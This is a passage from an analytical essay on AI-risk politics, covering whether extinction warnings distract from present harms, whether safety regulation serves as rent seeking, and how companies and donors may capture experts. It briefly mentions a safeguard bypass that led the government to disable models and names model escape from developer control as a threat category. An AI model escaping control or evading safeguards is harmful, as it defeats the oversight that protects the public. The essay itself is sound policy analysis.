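Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it and, if anything, of causing immediate harm too. Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. The strongest evidence for the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. But the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it, and its figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

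Participants read only five headlines and answered in the same survey, so Hoes and Gilardi could not measure the effect of years of such coverage. By 2024, even participants who were shown no headlines had presumably seen plenty of it elsewhere. Rating scales also let people express concern about every risk at once. The earlier studies did ask participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

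Even so, the simple claim that stories about extinction make people care less about bias or lost jobs is probably false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves open how such stories affect institutions, funding and regulators' attention.

### News coverage

Talk of extinction more plausibly distracts from present harms in the news than in people's minds, because editors have to choose what to cover. Coverage became more alarmed after ChatGPT appeared. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles in its sample using the language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and that more of the articles mentioned "AI risks" without explaining which.

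When researchers counted different AI risks separately, extinction made up a small part of the coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about short-term risks multiplied from January 2023, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described harms of AI. Existential risk came up in 7.2 per cent of them, societal risks such as job losses and political deception in 50.6 per cent, and legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy in 32.9 per cent. Environmental harm, one of the subjects critics say is neglected, came up in only 1.9 per cent.

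These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the articles, often disagreeing with human readers about the category, and the sample left out paywalled articles. The percentages also combine nearly three years of coverage, so they cannot show whether more coverage of one subject meant less of another.

Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-wing outlets. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found that when right-wing outlets in the United States wrote about failures of AI systems, they focused on mass harm and extinction, while left-wing outlets wrote about weak safeguards. By the autumn of 2026 a Republican president was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so the pattern may well have changed.

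Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied the lessons in news stories about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The words that distinguished North American stories included "risk", but also "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which are closer to the ethics community's complaints than to fears of extinction. North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap fell to 5.0 points after adjusting for the stories' generally negative tone. North American newspapers were also more negative about other subjects.

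Up to the autumn of 2024, present harms received much more coverage than extinction. Mollick and Marcus were complaining about 2026, after Coxon's resignation. They may be right about that year, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count for it.

### Research money

Counts of research papers indirectly indicate where the money goes. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent, but their number almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, because the conferences grew. At the large conferences on machine learning and language processing, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2 per cent and safety overtook it.

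Most of the new safety papers were not about extinction either. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work inside, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

Silva and Oduro are more troubled by what safety papers leave out. Only 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named black communities. This is partly because the definitions normally class research on social bias in language models as ethics. But Silva and Oduro also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, and only three described racial harm as a safety problem. They fear that as safety research becomes the standard way to evaluate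 AI, the tests will stop covering people who have already been harmed. This argument is better than the usual one about distraction because it holds even if no one loses funding.

The available grant figures do not suggest that ethics organisations lost funding in 2023. Grunewald found that the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to Gebru's institute that August. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over how many years. By comparison, a model called *AI safety philanthropic capital* implies that donors gave about $217 million to AI safety in 2025.

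Many of the safety donors would probably never have funded audits of hiring software, so ethics researchers did not necessarily lose what safety researchers gained. Total funding could also grow much larger. In September 2026, the news site TNW reported an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had charitable assets of roughly $370 billion, enough for about $37 billion of new giving a year, though presumably only part would go to AI safety.

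There is no good evidence that concern about existential risk has taken money away from research on present harms. Ethics researchers may nevertheless be getting a smaller share of a larger total. This is a guess, because no published data series on grants to both communities appears to cover the years since 2023.

### Lawmakers' time

Legislative time is much closer to fixed than philanthropic funding is, since committees can hear only so many bills. American legislators still gave present harms plenty of attention after the letters of 2023. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists bills in Congress on AI in political advertising, employers' surveillance of workers and digital copies of people's faces and voices. State legislators proposed more than 40 AI bills in 2023, and Texas and Connecticut passed laws aimed at discrimination. President Biden's executive order that October covered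 bias, fraud and job losses. However, introducing a bill takes little time, and many bills never pass.

*Regulating AI* (2026) examines the work of state committees on AI. The committees worried about privacy, misuse, overreliance and lost jobs, but they discussed AI's benefits in much more depth and mentioned no risks at all for agriculture. Hopes for AI seem to have drawn their attention away from present harms more than fears of extinction did.

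Other institutions provide better evidence for the distraction argument. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered topics related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harms, though the organisers said that other national and international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Britain's AI institute later dropped bias from its remit, but it gave security as the reason.

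Kayser-Bril gives the example of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who repeated the warning about extinction in a September 2023 speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. By his account, within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The order of events suggests a link, but fear of falling behind America and China could also explain her position. The European Union still adopted the act in 2024, with rules on the use of AI in hiring, credit and policing.

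The critics could be right even if opinion polls and headlines stayed the same, because talk of extinction could still influence whom officials invite to meetings, which specialists they hire and which rules they write first. A government institute that hires biologists to test whether models can help with weapons has less money to hire people who test for discrimination. The claim about lawmakers' time is therefore plausible for particular summits and agencies, but the record of American legislation gives it little support. A proper test would count hearings, staff and spending on each kind of risk year by year, and no published study appears to have done that.

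## Are calls for AI safety rules a form of rent seeking?

Some critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of AI because they want safety rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Economists call this rent seeking, which means using political influence to gain income or protection from competition without producing anything of value. If the critics are right, safety researchers have given credibility to a commercial effort to limit competition.

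### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

The economist Gordon Tullock described rent seeking in 1967, before it had a name. Economists had usually measured a tariff's harm by the purchases people gave up when prices rose. Tullock pointed out that a tariff also moves money from customers to the protected industry, and that industries will spend heavily to win such transfers. He compared this to theft, where the stolen goods still exist, but burglars spend time and money on stealing, householders buy locks, and none of this makes society richer.

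Anne Krueger coined the term "rent seeking" in 1974. She studied import licences, which let their holders buy foreign goods cheaply and sell them at a much higher price. Where governments gave out licences in proportion to a firm's capacity, firms built factories they did not need in order to qualify for more. Krueger estimated that rents from import licences in Turkey equalled about 15 per cent of national product in 1968.

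A company can gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Suppose one large AI company has 10 million subscribers and four small ones have 100,000 each, and every company makes a profit of $50 a year on each subscriber. A new law requires each company to spend $10 million a year on an outside evaluation of its models. The evaluation costs the large company $1 per subscriber and a small one $100. The small companies would each lose $5 million a year, so they close. If all their customers move to the large company, it earns another $20 million a year, which leaves it $10 million better off after paying for the evaluation.

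Now suppose the law exempts companies with fewer than a million subscribers. The small companies stay open, and the large one pays $10 million and gains nothing.

| Yearly profit | No law | Law for everyone | Law with an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $500 million | $510 million, once the small companies have closed | $490 million |
| Each small company | $5 million | A loss of $5 million, so it closes | $5 million |

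A small company that grew past a million subscribers would have to pay, but by then it would be making $50 million a year. A threshold therefore removes most of the large company's advantage if legislators set it high enough. But it doesn't help against rules such as a duty to withdraw a dangerous model after release, which would exclude open-weight developers of any size because they cannot recall the copies.

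The example also leaves out the benefits of the evaluation. If the evaluation prevents a disaster, the law may be worth having even though the large company profits from it.

Bruce Yandle, another American economist, explained in 1983 why self-interested firms often have respectable allies. Many places in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists sincerely supported these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the legal shops were closed. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

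### The charge from 2023 to 2025

Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He warned that the bootleggers in such alliances usually get what they want.

That October, Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main deep-learning team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies did not want to compete with open-source AI and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". In the same week LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of trying to capture regulation of the industry. Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time, so it stood to lose from the strict rules that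 LeCun thought would benefit its competitors.

The charge reached the White House in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about his fear of the systems the company was building. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

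Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported exemptions for small companies and that start-ups were among its most important customers. The exemptions are the better defence, because some start-ups train their own models and compete with Anthropic. A company could want to be rid of those competitors while keeping the start-ups that build products on its models.

In "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf warned that firms with an economic interest can shape the regulation of a new technology to benefit themselves, and that AI safety rules run this risk too. This general risk is a good reason to read each proposal closely, but it doesn't show that a company wrote a particular rule to exclude anyone.

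### What the charge predicts

Companies that wanted safety rules in order to exclude competitors would probably ask for rules with high fixed costs and resist exemptions for small firms and open models. They would want these rules wherever they did business and press for them hardest when cheap competitors appeared.

Altman's testimony to the American Senate in May 2023 is the best-known evidence for the charge of rent seeking. He proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke the rules. A licence is the sort of barrier that Krueger studied. But Altman also told the senators that regulation should leave room for small companies and open-source projects, and OpenAI repeated a few days later that models below a high threshold should need no licence or audit.

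OpenAI took a different position in Europe. In 2022 it told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk, a view that would have spared it the AI Act's heaviest duties if adopted. *Time* magazine revealed this lobbying in June 2023. In May 2023, within days of asking the Senate to require licences, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, though he soon took that back. A company trying to keep competitors out would have welcomed expensive duties for every maker of general-purpose models. OpenAI's conduct looks more like that of a firm that prefers rules on future systems to rules on the products it already sells.

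The timing does not fit the charge of rent seeking well either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones and cost much less to use. By March, Axios (2025) reported, the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. That month OpenAI asked the White House to protect companies from state laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, suggested that the US AI Safety Institute could be the main point of contact, according to Insurance Journal (2025). However, OpenAI also urged America and its allies to ban Chinese models that created security risks, so if it was trying to exclude a competitor, it was citing national security rather than the danger of extinction.

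OpenAI again asked for binding national rules on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers. Lehane also wrote that safety policy should not become a way to restrict open-weight models, and cited a letter defending them that OpenAI had signed.

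These exemptions count against the charge, but less than they might seem to. They do OpenAI little harm, because firms far from the frontier were not going to take its customers. The competitors that matter most are other giants, which the rules would bind equally, and rising companies. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

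OpenAI's earlier blueprint of June 2026 shows more clearly what kind of rules it wanted. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), most of what the proposed system needed in order to work did not yet exist, and OpenAI had left policymakers to build much of it. The outside evaluator in the blueprint could not stop a company from releasing a model. Such rules would do little to keep out newcomers or restrain OpenAI.

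A simpler explanation for these requests is the growth of state laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. It concluded that the best time for a compromise is after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are deeply entrenched. Frontier developers were in roughly this position in 2026, with laws in California, New York and Illinois. A Politico report, reposted by the advocacy group Encode, described OpenAI's plan to get similar laws through enough states to create a national standard "that the industry can live with". But self-interest does not easily explain everything OpenAI supported. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was pleasantly surprised when the company endorsed the Illinois bill, which required outside audits.

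Safety work can also help a company avoid rules altogether. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that some protective techniques can also serve this purpose, a use they called "anti-regulatory AI". For example, federated learning trains a model on data that stays on people's devices, so a company can claim that it never collected the data and that privacy law barely applies. Yew and Judge thought that safety evaluations, alignment techniques and even open-source releases could similarly steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

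This is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleged, since a company that avoids regulation doesn't burden its competitors. Yew and Judge describe how the techniques can benefit a company, which is not evidence of why its engineers developed them. A test for dangerous capabilities may well delay legislation, but it may also detect such capabilities.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the company had previously supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might miss them. He now thought the risks had arrived, and he wanted government to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with required testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

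Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Critics could point to Anthropic's 2025 endorsement of California's SB 53, in which the company said that the law would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did, so complying would cost them little extra. A commentary from Fudan University argued that Amodei's essay also served to advertise this head start to investors.

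The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover only developers that have built a model using more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, Chen Yuli (2026) counted five companies above these thresholds: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Chen Yuli concluded that latecomers would have to buy an absurdly expensive ticket to join them. But the rules would not apply to a latecomer until it, too, passed the thresholds. If complying then cost $20 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget.

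One part of the framework does fit the theory of exclusion. It proposes channels through which large developers could report "distillation attacks" to the government and to one another. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which is a cheap way to catch up. Anthropic treats this as a security problem, and a stolen capability could be dangerous, but distillation is also a commercial problem for the developer whose model is copied.

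On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out its main terms. The government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The danger would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies they evaluated could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Federal law would override state laws on disclosure,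 evaluation and incident reports, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Many safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

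Critics also objected to how hard it would be to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than existing law did, because it also prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on companies' security and on the automation of AI research.

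An Anthropic spokesperson at first called the draft's contents "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the wording on state laws. In a defence quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Cimino said that the damage thresholds came from Californian law, that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not limit state or federal regulation, and that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He compared it to powers to deal with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model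 down first and argue afterwards.

The draft is much better evidence of self-protection than of an attempt to exclude competitors. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would have asked for demanding audits by licensed evaluators, which only rich firms could easily afford. Anthropic's own framework had suggested exploring such licences and a system for randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to companies, but the draft let evaluators certify themselves. The framework had also listed several ways to limit the government's power, and the draft included a strong version of one of them, requiring the government to go to court. This would have given OpenAI, Google and xAI the same protection as Anthropic.

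Anthropic had a recent reason to want limits on the government's power to suspend models. In June 2026 a federal directive effectively forced the company to disable two of its models for all customers worldwide, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The government cited a way to bypass the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and said that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. The October draft would have barred officials from suspending a model without going to court, although Cimino said it would not replace export controls, which the government had used in June. Somebody who cared only about safety could also want a check on a government that might use safety powers to punish a company it disliked. But the draft protected companies from the government much more than it protected the public from companies,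 and Hashim was right to see business interests in that.

Whether this counts as rent seeking depends on how strictly one defines the term. Anthropic was using its influence to reduce its own legal risk, partly to the public's detriment, which is a common kind of political favour. But it was not gaining the protection from competition that Ng and Sacks had alleged.

### Scott Alexander's rebuttal

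The day before the leak, Scott Alexander, a blogger prominent in the rationalist community, defended the people giving the warnings in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He calls it "clearly false" that companies invented the danger to advertise their products, distract the public or capture regulators, and he gives three reasons.

One reason Alexander gives is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly bad outcome. He also names people who left well-paid jobs to give warnings, such as Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This is strong evidence that the fear does not depend on a salary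 from an AI company. It does not quite show that insiders and outsiders are equally worried, because Alexander cites a survey and a list of individuals without comparing how common the worry is in each group. Hinton, one of his independent experts, worked at Google until 2023.

Alexander also shows that the leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky. At OpenAI in 2017, he worried about an arms race between developers and hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on avoiding one. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. This supports Amodei's sincerity, but it also shows that commercial motives were strong at OpenAI from early on. By Alexander's account, Brockman's side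 usually won.

His remaining reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Events in 2026 partly support him. A company that persuades politicians its product could kill everyone may get a ban instead of a monopoly, and Sanders had already promised a bill to pause AI development. The government had also taken Anthropic's models offline over a safety flaw, which suggests that the company's warnings had given it little control over its regulators.

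Alexander refutes the crude version of the charge, in which executives invent a danger they do not believe in. This does not refute Yandle's version, which doesn't require anyone to lie. Sincere people can still write rules that favour their own company, and may do so more easily if they believe the world is safer with that company in front. Alexander's evidence about what Amodei believed in 2013 has no bearing on whether the evaluators in a 2026 bill should have licences.

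The call for a slower pace of development is a harder case than the draft bill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of hype, doomerism and regulatory capture, then asked the industry to slow the improvement of its models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that the concern might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to go public. A general slowdown would benefit whichever company was ahead.

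Altman and Musk responded favourably even though they were behind, which is odd if the proposal was a trap for them. Companies further back could also keep improving until they reached the frontier, so a slowdown would narrow the leaders' lead if it applied only to them and preserve it if it applied to everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had voluntarily done to follow them. An agreement among the leading developers could be a way to prevent a catastrophe, or it could be a cartel, and it could be both if the same few companies decided how fast everyone else could go.

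## Have companies or donors captured any of the groups?

Companies can lobby for favourable rules, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, and can also influence the experts whom legislators consult. Capture means steering regulators or experts towards the interests of the companies they should be scrutinising, or of their funders. In 1971 the American economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to gain control of their regulators and use them to keep competitors out. Researchers now also use the word when industries get weak rules or none. AI is especially prone to capture, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), because it changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

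Capture can be material, informational or cultural. Material capture works through benefits such as research grants, campaign donations or the prospect of a well-paid job after leaving government. Informational capture happens when officials depend on a company for facts about its products and the company chooses which to release. Cultural capture works through social influence, without the need for payment or secrecy. The legal scholar James Kwak, who studied the 2008 financial crisis, argued that regulators more readily adopt the views of people who resemble them, share their friends or have higher status.

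Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count industry influence as capture only if it results in a policy that harms the public interest. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts from universities, government and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts described each channel of influence as important.

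| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives put their case to officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund research, or promote researchers who agree with them | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
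| Status | Officials defer to executives' expertise or prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or pay for coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money to campaigns or favours to officials | 4 |

These counts show what the experts noticed, which may not be what works best. Most of them did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of them doubted that this applied to AI. Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence, not donors such as Open Philanthropy, which was then funding AI research at RAND, the think tank where they did the study.

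Capture appears nearly everywhere if it is defined more loosely. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The list includes companies' disputed readings of copyright and privacy law, which may be misconduct without influencing any regulator. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture there is.

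It is much easier to show that somebody took money than to show that the money changed their conclusions. Research on tobacco came close to showing the latter. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that 94 per cent of those by people with ties to the tobacco industry concluded it was harmless, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for any of the three AI communities, so the case for capture has to rely on who paid, what they stood to gain, and what happened when experts disagreed with the funders.

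### Corporate money in AI ethics

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) looked for corporate funding among 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Forty-nine had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015. Of these, 19 had received grants or awards from large technology companies, 14 had not, and 16 gave too little information to tell. The paper concludes that 58 per cent of ethics faculty take such money, but this leaves out the 16 unknowns. Of all 49, 39 per cent are known to have taken it.

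Their tables also show that 48 of the 83 AI professors whose funding they could trace, again 58 per cent, had taken corporate money, so ethics researchers were no more dependent on companies than their colleagues were. If past jobs, internships and graduate fellowships are counted as well, 32 of the 33 ethics professors with known histories had some tie to a company. Google also sponsored the FAccT conference in each of its first three years.

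Abdalla and Abdalla compare all this to the tobacco industry, whose lawyers refused to fund any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Litigation made that public. No court has forced technology companies to open their files in the same way, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies intend to influence academics. They think funding distorts research regardless, because professors adjust their proposals to suit whoever awards the grants. That is plausible, but people with such ties can evidently remain critics. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a circle of people at FAccT who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

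Money may influence which questions researchers ask more than how they answer them. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 were on harms to thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots. They suggest that one reason is industry's hold on academic research and another is that these harms are hard to measure, but they admit that their list of reasons rests heavily on their own perception.

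Gebru's departure from Google shows what an employer can do when it dislikes a conclusion. In late 2020 her managers told her to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots" or remove the names of Google's staff from it, because they thought it ignored relevant research. She set conditions for agreeing and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google said it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says the company fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with her, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. The paper came out in March.

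Other companies closed whole teams. After Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company laid off most of a group that had found Twitter's algorithm gave right-leaning politicians more reach than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven, then closed it in March 2023, though it kept a separate office that sets rules for responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of the staff to generative AI.

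Several of these cuts were part of much larger layoffs, so they do not prove that the companies were punishing criticism. But because a company can stop employing its critics, the researchers who remain will tend to be those whose conclusions it can tolerate, even if none of them has changed their views or their writing to suit it. Researchers who leave for independent institutes depend on foundations instead, which have no AI products to protect but still decide whose work continues.

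### The safety community's donors and employers

The safety community's largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon had started with $2.9 million from the foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

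Three senators central to work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, and his fellow came straight from OpenAI. Critics worried about the foundation's ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's staff sat on Anthropic's board. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said these interests were "all kind of hidden" from lawmakers. Raji, who had repeated the *Gender Shades* audit, feared that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply.

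The foundation replied that it took no active part in choosing or placing fellows, that its grant to OpenAI bought no shares, and that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies most. Moskovitz promised to give away any return on his Anthropic investment. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which the foundation said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity.

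Politico established who paid and what the fellows worked on, but did not identify any provision that a fellow wrote to please a donor. Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing that June, which counts against the theory that the foundation's allies wanted licences for Anthropic's benefit. It is also unclear whether the money changed anyone's views. Jeff Alstott of RAND, for example, was already a well-known effective altruist when he sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff, in the same month that RAND received $5.5 million from the foundation for research on AI risk. Donations like these probably do more to add experts who already agree with the donor than to change experts' minds, and a senator with a single technical adviser will hear most about the risks that adviser has studied.

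AI companies soon paid for congressional staff too. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money for six new AI fellows in the Senate. Horizon contributed another $150,000. A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had proposed the programme, but the science association that ran it said the companies had no say in who got the posts. Heinrich and Rounds now had fellows from both programmes.

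Without such fellows, Congress might depend on companies even more. Travis Moore, who founded another fellowship programme, told Bordelon that as a congressional aide he could find nobody in the building to explain a cybersecurity bill, so he asked a big technology company. Companies still offer that kind of help. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, June 2026) describes how an industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Texas to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

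Safety researchers inside the companies have fared much like Google's ethicists. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic, so he still depended on a frontier company.

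The agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign is better evidence of an attempt at capture than any grant, because it tied departing OpenAI employees' shares directly to what they could say. Some spoke out anyway, though nobody can count those who stayed silent. OpenAI dropped the agreement in May 2024 after it became public.

### Who gains from free models?

The open-source community depends on companies in a different way, because few other organisations can afford to train a large model and give it away. A company gains when products used alongside its own become cheaper. Nvidia sells the chips that run most models, so free models bring it customers. Venture investors such as Andreessen's firm own start-ups that would have to pay OpenAI or Google for access if there were no free models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's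 business, and that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system the way it had depended on Apple's.

These interests brought the companies together in Washington. Politico's *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) described how IBM and Meta led a loose campaign against rules on frontier models, joined by Nvidia, Andreessen's firm and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Andreessen's firm has since begun spending on elections, alongside OpenAI's president.

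The belief that software should be free is decades older than Llama, so Meta cannot have bought it. The Open Source Initiative accepted money from Meta and then published a definition that Llama did not meet, the opposite of what one would expect from a captured group. But companies like Meta control the supply of large models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and developers who disagreed could do little about it.

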